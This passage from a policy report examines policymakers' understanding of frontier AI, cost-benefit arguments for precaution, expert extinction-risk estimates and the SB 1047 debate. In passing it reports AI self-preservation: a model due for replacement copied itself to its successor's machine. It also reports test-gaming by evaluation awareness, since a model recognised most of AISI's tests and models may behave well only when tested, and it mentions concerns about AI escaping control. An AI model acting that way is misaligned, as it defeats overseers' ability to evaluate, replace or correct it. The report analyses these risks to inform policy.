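When asked in an open-ended question about the biggest gap in the national security community's understanding of AI, respondents most often complained that their colleagues underestimated the pace of change. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Many also described a shortage of technical expertise, especially among senior officials, which leaves the government relying on companies whose claims it cannot check. Some feared that companies could use this dependence to shape policy for their own profit.

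Respondents disagreed on whether their colleagues overestimate or underestimate AI. One accused AI companies of claiming that everything is possible when their models "fail drastically" in national security settings. Another thought that officials underestimated AI and did not yet "feel the AGI". A third said that the community makes both mistakes. That is plausible, because a model may be excellent at finding software flaws but still be difficult to build into military equipment. Officials who depend on vendors could make either mistake.

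The respondents were describing other people, and more than 93% of them had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Specialists in any field tend to think that generalists neglect it. Language models helped sort the written answers into themes, and people checked the results, so "most often" is only a rough measure. The complaint about dependence is more credible than the rest because events support it, notably CISA's lack of access to Mythos in April.

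### Legislators, their staff and local officials

Polls of legislators are older and ask simpler questions. In May 2023, YouGov surveyed 108 British MPs, a sample representative of the House of Commons at the time, for Appraise, a network of people who work on AI policy and advocacy. Only 23% felt they understood AI's implications for citizens and society, according to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* adds that 44% were more optimistic than pessimistic about AI and 27% were more pessimistic, so some MPs held an opinion about AI's effects without feeling that they understood them. Verdict reported that 69% lacked confidence in regulators' ability to handle AI. The poll predates the Bletchley summit, and the 2024 general election replaced many of the MPs who took part.

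The surveys with the best sampling covered local officials in the United States, who have much less power over frontier models. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) used random samples of elected officials from counties, towns and cities, with 524 respondents in 2022 and 504 in 2023. A little over half did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% did. Many had no pressing reason to learn, since 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years.

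ChatGPT came out in the twelve months between the two survey rounds. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and the share expecting AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Being able to try ChatGPT, and the publicity around it, probably changed officials' feelings about AI more than their knowledge of its long-term effects, although Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out other causes. Some questions included an "I don't know" option, and about a quarter of respondents chose it when asked how AI would affect the chance of a war between great powers.

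Parliaments have also begun to survey their own members and staff, mainly to plan training. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Building AI literacy in parliaments* (2026) describes a questionnaire that the National Assembly of Zambia sent to all its MPs and staff. Of those who replied, 59% said they understood ethical considerations, 47% said they understood privacy concerns, and 92% wanted continuous training. A 2025 survey in the French National Assembly found that 41% of administrative staff used AI tools. These results are about general AI literacy, so they don't show whether MPs know about frontier models such as Mythos.

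At the same event, a participant from the Norwegian parliament said that political advisers may know much more about AI than the members they serve, a gap that none of these surveys measured. If so, a parliament's average knowledge could rise while its members still depend on whoever briefs them.

Evidence about the US Congress is mostly anecdotal. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a House roundtable held nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos. One member worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, another asked about AI-made pornography, and a third feared that a model's moral conclusions might stop American forces from using lethal force. In *What Washington Says About AGI*, zroe1 tried to cover Congress more fully by having an AI model research every member's position, but warned that such summaries are subjective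 and noisy. The summaries also depend on what politicians choose to say in public, which may reveal little about what they know.

### What campaigners report from briefings

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, has briefed well over a hundred British parliamentarians. Its post *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) reports that very few were up to date on AI or its risks, and estimates that 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with AI. A 2026 sequel, *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, says parliamentarians were very surprised to hear that no engineer programs AI systems to deceive their users or resist being shut down. It adds that an MP's office often has only two to five staff, who have little time to read technical papers.

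The lawmakers' surprise is informative because the fact that caused it is uncontroversial and basic to understanding loss of control. But ControlAI benefits from portraying lawmakers as uninformed and open to persuasion, and no independent observer recorded the meetings. The lawmakers who accepted an invitation may also have known more about AI than their colleagues, or been easier to convince.

By 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies had signed ControlAI's statement. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026) reports that about half of those who had not already supported the cause signed after a briefing. Both authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI, which they declare as a conflict of interest. The statement reports what prominent people have said about extinction, says that superintelligent AI would compromise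 security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A parliamentarian could sign it while thinking extinction very unlikely, so the signatures are evidence of support for regulation but only weak evidence of belief in the extinction risk.

A briefing of this kind also mixes knowledge with belief. ControlAI's explanation that harmful behaviour can emerge without anybody programming it is sound, but its further claim that superintelligence cannot be developed safely is disputed. A lawmaker who has just learned the first from a campaigner may accept the second on the same authority. Companies have far more chances to mix knowledge with belief in this way. Using official disclosures, the same two authors counted 8.7 industry voices for every voice from outside industry in the AI-related meetings of ministers at Britain's technology department between late 2024 and the end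 of 2025. They accept that such meetings are a normal part of a minister's job.

### Which answers anyone has checked

None of these surveys tested policymakers' knowledge of frontier models against published correct answers. Nearly all the figures for general AI literacy are self-reported, and people can overrate or underrate their own knowledge. An MP who has tried a chatbot twice may feel well informed, while one who reads evaluation reports may give a lower rating because they are more aware of what they don't know. The Zambian survey found "widespread misconceptions" about AI, which implies that someone compared the replies with the facts, but the Inter-Parliamentary Union's account does not list the misconceptions.

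IST's survey came closest to measuring knowledge of current capabilities. It asked 42 respondents, mostly cybersecurity experts, what today's AI agents can do. Of these, 92% thought agents could find software vulnerabilities autonomously, and 82% thought they could match human experts on specific cyber tasks. IST did not score the answers, but what Mythos had already done supports the first view. It is reassuring that cyber specialists had kept up, but their answers are little evidence of what diplomats or budget officials know.

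Other questions about the present have no agreed answer. Among 25 respondents, mostly experts on weapons of mass destruction, 33% believed AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons development, and another 37% expected it to within two or three years. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said at the launch that she rarely finds so much agreement among people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. The security experts may know more about attackers, or they may underestimate how hard the laboratory work is.

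The forecasts, like those in surveys of AI researchers, can't be checked until their dates arrive, but IST's data checks found one kind of error. For each timeline question, respondents gave the years by which they thought the event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. Nineteen of the 111 put the years in an impossible order, such as a 10% date later than the 50% date. IST corrected two obvious reversals and kept only the central estimate from the other seventeen. These errors are not about AI, but they suggest that about one in six of these experienced officials struggled to express uncertainty in numbers, which is how advisers often present the risk to them.

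AISI could test legislators' knowledge of frontier models by mixing ten findings from its recent evaluations with ten things that no model has yet managed, and asking legislators to tell them apart. It would have to replace the questions every few months. Finding volunteers would be harder than writing the test, because a minister who failed would risk bad press. IST got candid answers from senior people by promising never to attribute them, and AISI would probably need to make the same promise.

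## Why a small or unknown chance of catastrophe can justify action

Most of the national security professionals who answered IST's survey put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within 50 years below 1%. A minister who agrees with them may still have reason to act now. People often pay to prevent things they do not expect to happen. A homeowner who thinks a fire very unlikely still buys a smoke alarm, and the purchase is sensible even if the house never burns.

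The argument for treating AI in the same way has four premises:

1. The loss would be enormous.
2. The chance of it is not so small that a government can ignore it.
3. Some available measure would reduce that chance.
4. The measure costs less than the reduction is worth.

If all four are true, a government should act even though the catastrophe will probably never happen. Sceptics and advocates mostly argue about how likely the catastrophe is, and much less about whether any measure would make it less likely, although the case for acting fails if none would.

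### Price's low bar

In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price sets out a basic rule of risk management: the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was partly answering a *Nature* editorial that had dismissed talk of an AI doomsday, and he wanted a slogan as easy to remember as "correlation is not causation".

His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Elastic seals in the booster rockets had failed after a cold night. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier, and the day before the launch they argued for hours that it was too dangerous to fly. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, then overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected. NASA's management said it aimed for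 a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, but the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put it at about 1 in 100. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster, which is close to the engineers' figure.

An AI catastrophe could kill eight billion people instead of seven people, so Price takes a stricter standard from commercial aviation. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per ten million flights. He treats this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept from AI that threatens the species. The comparison is loose because the aviation figure is a rate per flight, and it is not clear what would count as one flight for AI. It also leaves out what it would cost to make AI that safe.

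Price then turns to the burden of proof, using a contrast from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, whereas a criminal court lets some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Wrongly dismissing an existential risk would be far worse than wrongly worrying about one, so Price thinks anyone who wants to dismiss the risk needs an exceptionally strong case.

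A doctor will order a blood test on a faint suspicion but will want much better evidence before opening the patient's chest. Similarly, Price's low bar applies only to taking a risk seriously. Whether a particular measure is justified depends on its drawbacks and how well it works.

### The threshold for acting

A short formula combines these considerations. Let p be the chance of the harm if the government does nothing new, L the loss if the harm occurs, r the share of the risk that a measure removes, and C the measure's cost. The measure is worth taking if

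p × r × L > C

so p has to be above a threshold of

p = C ÷ (r × L)

Suppose that a programme of testing and security costs $50 billion and removes 10% of the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, which makes the catastrophe a loss of $100 trillion. The programme is then worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe without it is above 0.5% ($50 billion divided by a tenth of $100 trillion). If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the threshold falls to about 1 in 160,000. A minister who put the chance of extinction at 1 in 1,000 should therefore pay for the programme.

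Both L and C are open to dispute. The $10 million figure comes from decisions about small risks to Americans, and multiplying it by the world's population gives a sum hundreds of times larger than the world's annual output. Valuing each life at $1 million instead raises the threshold for extinction to 1 in 16,000. Counting the people who would otherwise be born in the future would lower it again. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also multiplies probability by average loss, and points out that this calculation cannot produce an agreed value for humanity's future.

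C must include what people give up as well as what the government spends. If a measure delayed a medical advance by one year and a million people died as a result, the delay alone would cost $10 trillion at the same value per life. The threshold for extinction would rise to about 1 in 800. For the catastrophe that kills 10 million people, no probability would be high enough to justify the measure. The argument therefore supports cheap precautions much more easily than a long halt to AI development.

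### When nobody knows whether a measure works

Ignorance about the models leaves both p and r unknown. Advocates of precaution often cite this ignorance as a reason to act, because nobody can rule out that p is high, but not knowing r weakens their case. The next table keeps the cost at $50 billion and changes only the share of the risk that the programme removes.

| Share of the risk removed (r) | Threshold if 10 million people would die | Threshold if 8 billion people would die |
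|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 1 in 160,000 |
| 1% | 5% | 1 in 16,000 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 1 in 1,600 |
| 0.01% | Not worth it even if the catastrophe is certain | 1 in 160 |
| 0 | Never worth it | Never worth it |

Compulsory testing shows why r is hard to estimate. It prevents a catastrophe only if testers get to see the dangerous model, the tests reveal the danger, and officials then stop the release. If each step has a 50% chance of happening, r is 12.5%. If models recognise tests and behave so well in them that the tests expose only one dangerous model in fifty, r drops to 0.5%. These figures are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. GPT-6.2 Astra recognised most of AISI's tests, which is a reason to fear that testing would miss a lot.

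Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor think r is low for restrictions on who may have a powerful model. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they compare such restrictions with controls on nuclear weapons. Those weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is very hard to do without, but AI has no equivalent, and they expect adversaries to match the best models within months. They would rather strengthen society's defences, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power grids find flaws in their software. One advantage is that r then depends much less on understanding the models. A company that refuses to ship the DNA of a dangerous virus blocks that order even if nobody knows how capable the customer's AI is. These defences are mostly useful against misuse, though,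 and would do less against a system that had escaped human control.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones builds the effectiveness of spending into a full economic model that counts only people alive now. His central case assumes a one-time 1% chance that AI kills everyone about ten years from now. It also assumes that unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and that spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year until the danger arrives, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

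Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other assumptions. On average the best level of spending was 8.1% of GDP, but in 33% of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was tiny or the spending did too little to reduce it. It falls to zero if the spending is five times less effective than in the central case, or if the initial risk is 0.1% rather than 1%. Jones nevertheless told Gilson (2026) that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now", and suggested at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

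The simulations cannot show how effective real spending would be, because Jones drew his values for effectiveness evenly from a range between useless and almost perfect. That is a reasonable way to represent complete ignorance, but it assumes that excellent results are as likely as poor ones. His comparison with Covid-19 has a similar weakness. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, which suggests that people will pay a lot to avoid such dangers. But people already knew that staying apart slows the spread of a virus, and no measure against loss of control of AI is as well understood.

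A measure can also increase the risk, in which case r is negative and no value of p would justify the measure. This would happen if strict rules in one country moved development to a place with weaker safeguards.

### How far experts disagree

Experts' estimates of p differ widely. In the largest survey, conducted in 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%.

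Long discussion does not seem to produce agreement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections, debated threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. The two groups still disagreed widely about AI at the end, as Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology.

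| Who | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, with no date | Median 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction because of AI by 2100 | Median 3%; middle half 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | The same | Median 0.38%; middle half from almost zero to 1% |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | That AI "turns out catastrophic" | 20% |
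| Dario Amodei | Something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation | 10–25% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Human extinction, with no date | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams of OpenAI, 2026 | Human extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

The quotes from Bengio and Amodei come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which cites them in support of a treaty. The last two estimates come from Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

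People disagree less than their figures suggest, because some are estimating different things. A civilisational disaster need not cause extinction, so Amodei could consistently put the chance of disaster at 25% and the chance of extinction at 2%. Williams estimates the danger if governments do nothing, and someone who expects them to step in will give a lower figure for the same danger. In the formula, p is the chance of harm without the new measure, so it should be an estimate like Williams's. A minister who used a forecast that already assumed good regulation could wrongly conclude that regulation was unnecessary.

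The wording of a question also affects the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date moved by more than 69 years when surveys asked about the full automation of labour instead of machines that could do most human jobs. Those questions were about when advanced AI would arrive, but there is no reason to think that wording affects estimates of the chance of extinction any less.

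The result also depends on who chooses to answer. More than two years later, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly reworded version of the question to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event began, their mean estimate was 50.5%, three times that of the AI researchers. The new wording and the passage of time may explain some of the difference, but people who attend an event on existential risk are also not typical.

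Even when people answer the same question, they have different kinds of AI in mind. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool that people can always switch off, while the other expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Of those surveyed, 35% agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that misbehave, and 51% expected such drives to emerge.

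Field also found that the least concerned participants were the least familiar with safety research. Of the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Field infers that better explanations might narrow the gap. But people who find the danger implausible have less reason to read about it, so their doubts may explain why they are unfamiliar with the research. Only about 10% of those Field contacted took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

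Officials should be especially careful about asking a chatbot for an estimate. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. They were probably repeating an average of what people have written, so agreement among several chatbots does not show that experts agree.

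### Whether the estimates are too unreliable to use

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should ignore these figures. They argue that forecasters have only a few ways to convince a sceptic, and that none works here. Car insurers estimate risk from past accidents, but there is no past case of AI causing human extinction. Comparisons with animal extinctions or the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. The blogger titotal similarly argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line of deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but would describe current AI and not the future systems that people worry about.

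Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid without having seen one hit the Earth. They have observed thousands of small impacts, know how much rarer impacts become as asteroids get larger, and can calculate how much energy would cause a global disaster. AI researchers have no comparable theory for estimating existential risk, because the risk depends on future inventions and how people govern them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore call estimates of AI risk "feelings dressed up as numbers".

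They also think a forecaster's record on other questions doesn't help in judging his forecasts of rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything, and another who is just as good except that he never gives a figure below 1%. The second would greatly overstate a one-in-a-million risk, but under a common scoring method it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that he was worse. They suspect that real forecasters also give figures that are too high, partly because people who think AI could change the world are more likely to study it.

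Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is political as well as statistical. They say a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and that "an expert feels that it's 10%" is a poor one. They also doubt that officials know what to do with such estimates. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. That is about a thousand times higher than an estimate they would call optimistic.

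Price replies that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise, contested and based on expert judgement. The shuttle's engineers had no large trials of its seals in cold weather either, though they had at least designed the system they were worried about. He argues that when a decision is unavoidable, people have to work with rough estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. A minister who rejects every estimate and does nothing is still acting as though p × r × L were smaller than C.

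*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response from a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stating probabilities makes people accountable, because others can check who was right about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) tested this on the 38 tournament questions that already had answers. The most accurate participants did not consistently hold any particular view about existential risk, so accuracy on those questions could not show whose estimate of the risk to trust, which favours Narayanan and Kapoor on this point.

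The same results also weaken their claim that anyone who uses the estimates should prefer the superforecasters' lower ones. The superforecasters had on average given a 9.7% chance to the progress that AI went on to make on four benchmarks, while the specialists had given it 24.6%. For example, superforecasters thought there was a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. This gives some reason to doubt that forecasters' errors are all overestimates, although underestimating progress is not the same as underestimating the risk of extinction.

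Narayanan and Kapoor themselves made a forecast when they wrote that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). If the evidence is too thin to estimate the risk, it is hard to see how it could show whether restrictions would raise or lower it.

The unreliability of the estimates matters more for expensive measures. For the $50 billion programme that removes 10% of the extinction risk, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is about 600 times the threshold, so the programme would be worthwhile even if their estimate were far too high. For an equally effective measure costing $50 trillion, the threshold is about 0.6%. The AI experts' median of 3% would justify it and the superforecasters' median would not, so the case for spending about half the world's annual output would depend on which group's estimate was more accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection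 is strong against measures of that size. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and are helpful even if the risk is negligible.

### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying a chance by a loss can lead to absurd conclusions if the loss is large enough. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. The man doesn't believe him, but however small a chance he allows that the promise is true, the stranger can name a reward so large that multiplying the two makes handing over the wallet a good bet. Someone who always followed this formula could be exploited by anyone who promised a large enough reward.

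Narayanan and Kapoor see this danger in arguments that count all the people who might ever live. If extinction is an almost infinite loss, preventing it takes priority over everything else, however unlikely extinction is. One answer is to leave those future people out, as Jones does in his calculation. Most of his simulations still support spending large sums, so the case for action does not have to depend on counting them.

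Price answers that the objection is reasonable in general but hardly relevant to AI, where the probabilities that experts give are "very far from tiny". That is true of the figures in the table, but his answer depends on those figures having some connection with reality, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. Price would appeal to the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and leading AI researchers deserve more attention than a stranger in the street. But their expertise is in building AI, and nobody has experience of predicting extinction.

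The chance that a given measure will prevent extinction, p × r, may be tiny even if p is not. If the risk of extinction is 1% and a measure removes a thousandth of it, the measure has a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving humanity, and the formula would justify spending up to $800 billion on it. Governments act on tiny probabilities when they regulate aviation, but there are so many flights that making each one slightly safer will predictably save lives. A measure against extinction will probably either save everyone or make no difference. There is no agreed point at which the chance of success becomes too small to act on, so a government can more easily defend measures that have a realistic chance of working.

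### Avoiding the worst case

Someone who thinks that no probability estimate is meaningful needs a decision rule that doesn't use probabilities. The best known is maximin, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. For example, a power company might be deciding whether to let an AI agent run its grid without supervision. The worst outcome of agreeing is a long national blackout that kills many people, while the worst outcome of refusing is that the company keeps paying its human operators. Under maximin, the company should refuse, and nobody has to estimate how likely the blackout is.

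The maximin rule is much less useful to a government deciding whether to halt the development of frontier models. If the government allows development, the worst outcome is that humanity loses control of a superintelligence and goes extinct. But a halt could also end in extinction. A hostile state might ignore it and build the same system with less care, or a pandemic might kill everyone because the AI that could have designed a vaccine in time was never built. When the worst outcomes are equally bad, maximin gives no reason to prefer either option.

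Many people apply a stricter version of the rule, which forbids any action that might lead to a catastrophe. That version forbids both allowing AI development and halting it, but each side in the debate tends to apply the rule only to the option it dislikes. Those who fear loss of control describe the worst that could follow from building AI, while Trump and Vance focus on the worst that could follow from falling behind China. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also by Narayanan and Kapoor, adds another worst case for the second side, that drastic interventions to control a future superintelligence could make things much worse.

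Maximin also assigns no value to making a disaster less likely. A measure that cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 0.1% would be worthless under the rule, because extinction would still be the worst possible outcome. Almost anyone would want that measure, but their reason would be that 0.1% is better than 10%, which relies on the probabilities the rule was meant to avoid. A government that cannot say whether the risk is 1% or 10% can often still judge that one policy is more likely than another to reduce it.

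## Whether to act early or wait for evidence

A government does not have to take a worthwhile precaution immediately. By next year officials may know better which danger they face and which safeguards work, so a rule written then could do more good. But by then it may also be too late to prevent the harm.

Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting early and waiting for evidence the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. In the 2026 edition of their review, they warn that acting on limited evidence can lead to "ineffective or even harmful" policies, and that waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. In the January 2025 edition, they described the danger of early action more mildly, saying that measures might turn out "ineffective or unnecessary".

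The dilemma of whether to act early or wait for evidence has been traced partly to a shortage of scientific understanding, which makes tests before release a poor guide to real use. In one study, researchers fine-tuned models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Waiting may allow the science to improve, but companies also keep much of their evidence private, and time alone won't make them disclose it.

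The evidence also goes out of date. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl announced an extra update after the report's first edition because a yearly review could not keep up. A government that waits for settled research may wait indefinitely, since companies may be selling the next generation of models before researchers understand the last.

### A two-step model

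In a simple model of the choice between acting early and waiting, a government can prevent a loss L by acting now at cost C. The danger has a probability p of being real, and if the government waits, it will learn whether it is. If the danger is real, there is a probability q that the loss occurs before the government finds out. Otherwise the government learns in time, pays C then and prevents the loss. If the danger is not real, waiting costs nothing.

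The average cost of waiting is therefore p × q × L, for the cases in which the government is too late, plus p × (1 − q) × C, for the cases in which it acts in time. Acting now costs C whatever happens, so it is the better choice if

C × (1 − p(1 − q)) < p × q × L

If p is 10% and q is 20%, waiting saves 92% of C on average but carries a 2% chance of suffering L. The expected saving equals the expected loss when L is 46 times C. The table gives this break-even multiple for other values of p and q.

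| Chance that the danger is real (p) | 5% chance of being too late (q) | 20% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,981 | 496 | 199 |
| 10% | 181 | 46 | 19 |
| 50% | 21 | 6 | 3 |

If the government has the option of waiting, acting now is justified only at a higher probability of catastrophe. A $50 billion programme that removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe killing 10 million people passes the earlier threshold test if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.5%. If the government can wait, with a 20% chance of being too late, it should start the programme now only if the chance of catastrophe is above about 2.5%. If the chance is between those two figures, the programme is worthwhile but the government should wait to start it.

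When p and q are both small, doubling either one roughly halves the break-even loss. The expert surveys described earlier covered p but not q. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely but expects no warning may have as much reason to act early as someone who thinks it is fairly likely but expects plenty of warning.

The model assumes that waiting produces an answer without any effort, but somebody has to test the AI models, with enough access to find the danger, so q depends partly on what the government does in the meantime. It also assumes that the measure will cost the same and work as well later. A later measure may be cheaper because officials know what to target, or useless because a developer has already published a dangerous model's weights. Two further assumptions are that everyone will accept the evidence when it arrives and that acting now prevents the loss completely. Finally,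 the model includes only one government and no rival that might move ahead.

### California's veto and the reports that followed

In 2024, California's legislature tried to act early by passing SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training began, be able to shut a model down promptly, and undergo outside audits. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

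Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He objected that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. He was also concerned about innovation in California, home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He wrote that any Californian approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

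Although he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he called for safety protocols. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, found this hard to reconcile with the veto, because the bill mainly required developers to write, publish and follow such protocols. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener denied that the bill lacked an empirical basis. He added that the companies now faced no binding restrictions, only unenforceable voluntary commitments.

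Some of Newsom's objections conflict with each other. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the remedy is to cover more models, which would burden more innovators. His point about the settings where AI is used applies better to discrimination than to weapons. A faulty lending algorithm does harm only where a lender uses it, but a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous wherever a malicious user can reach it. His objection about evidence was stronger, because most of the company findings that later impressed his own advisers did not exist yet.

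Eight months later, legislators were still weighing the same problem. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a hearing on 27 May, compared frontier models with simpler systems that help decide who gets a job, a flat or medical care. It described the harms of the simpler systems as concrete and common, and the risks of frontier models as "for the moment, speculative and remote", though with consequences that could be "catastrophic or even existential".

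The committee did list some evidence. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and describe how to produce them, all within an hour. In an experiment, a model due to be replaced copied itself to the computer meant for its successor. The committee noted that such behaviour had appeared in research settings and that experts disagreed about what it meant. The MIT exercise is also limited, because it shows that chatbots will supply instructions but not that a novice could carry them out in a laboratory.

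The experts whom Newsom had commissioned at the time of the veto published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). They took no position on any bill, but they rejected the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. They also accept historical comparisons, simulations and tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. They argue that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. This comparison overstates how well AI harms can be predicted, because AI forecasting has no theory as well tested as nuclear physics.

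The historical cases cited for acting early are about missed opportunities. Engineers designed the early internet for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that was supposed to count the connected machines, and within a day it had compromised 5–10% of them. The weaknesses it exposed survived as the internet became commercial, because so much already depended on the original design. Tobacco companies confirmed the harms of smoking in their own research, then paid for publicity that stressed doubt about those harms. Oil companies' scientists predicted global warming fairly accurately while the industry publicly called such projections uncertain.

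The danger was real in all these cases, so they show how much harm delay can do when a danger is real, but not how often early alarms are false. The tobacco and oil companies also had evidence of the danger and hid it. That is a good argument for making AI companies disclose what they know, but a weaker one for restricting models whose dangers nobody has yet found.

Bommasani and colleagues reported that the evidence had grown since the veto, and even since their draft in March. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one evaluation. OpenAI expected its models to cross its threshold for helping novices create known biological threats "in the near future". Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off an early warning for cyberattacks. This evidence arrived before any disaster,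 so those who had favoured waiting could argue that waiting had worked. But most of it came from the companies' own reports, and a less candid developer could have withheld it.

The experts mainly advised making such evidence less dependent on developers' candour. They recommended that developers publish their safety practices and report harmful incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers and outside testers. California later followed this approach in a transparency law, SB 53.

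### Whether demanding evidence prevents people from finding it

Supporters of "evidence-based AI policy" fairly point out that a restriction burdens people at once, often people who have done nothing wrong, to prevent a harm that may never happen. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several versions of this argument before criticising it. Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued in a 2024 article that "highly committal" policies should require a high standard of evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, would keep existing rules until researchers understand the "marginal risk" of AI, the danger it adds to what people can already do with computers. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047 on the grounds that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models.

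Marginal risk is a useful test, and the California experts also recommend it. If a search engine already gives a would-be attacker the same help, restricting a chatbot achieves little. Lofgren's version is harder to defend because, taken literally, it requires evidence of mass casualties that only a disaster could supply. The demand for evidence can also stop action on present harms. Jacob Helberg, speaking about the Trump administration's priorities, said there had been no "massive evidence" of AI discrimination.

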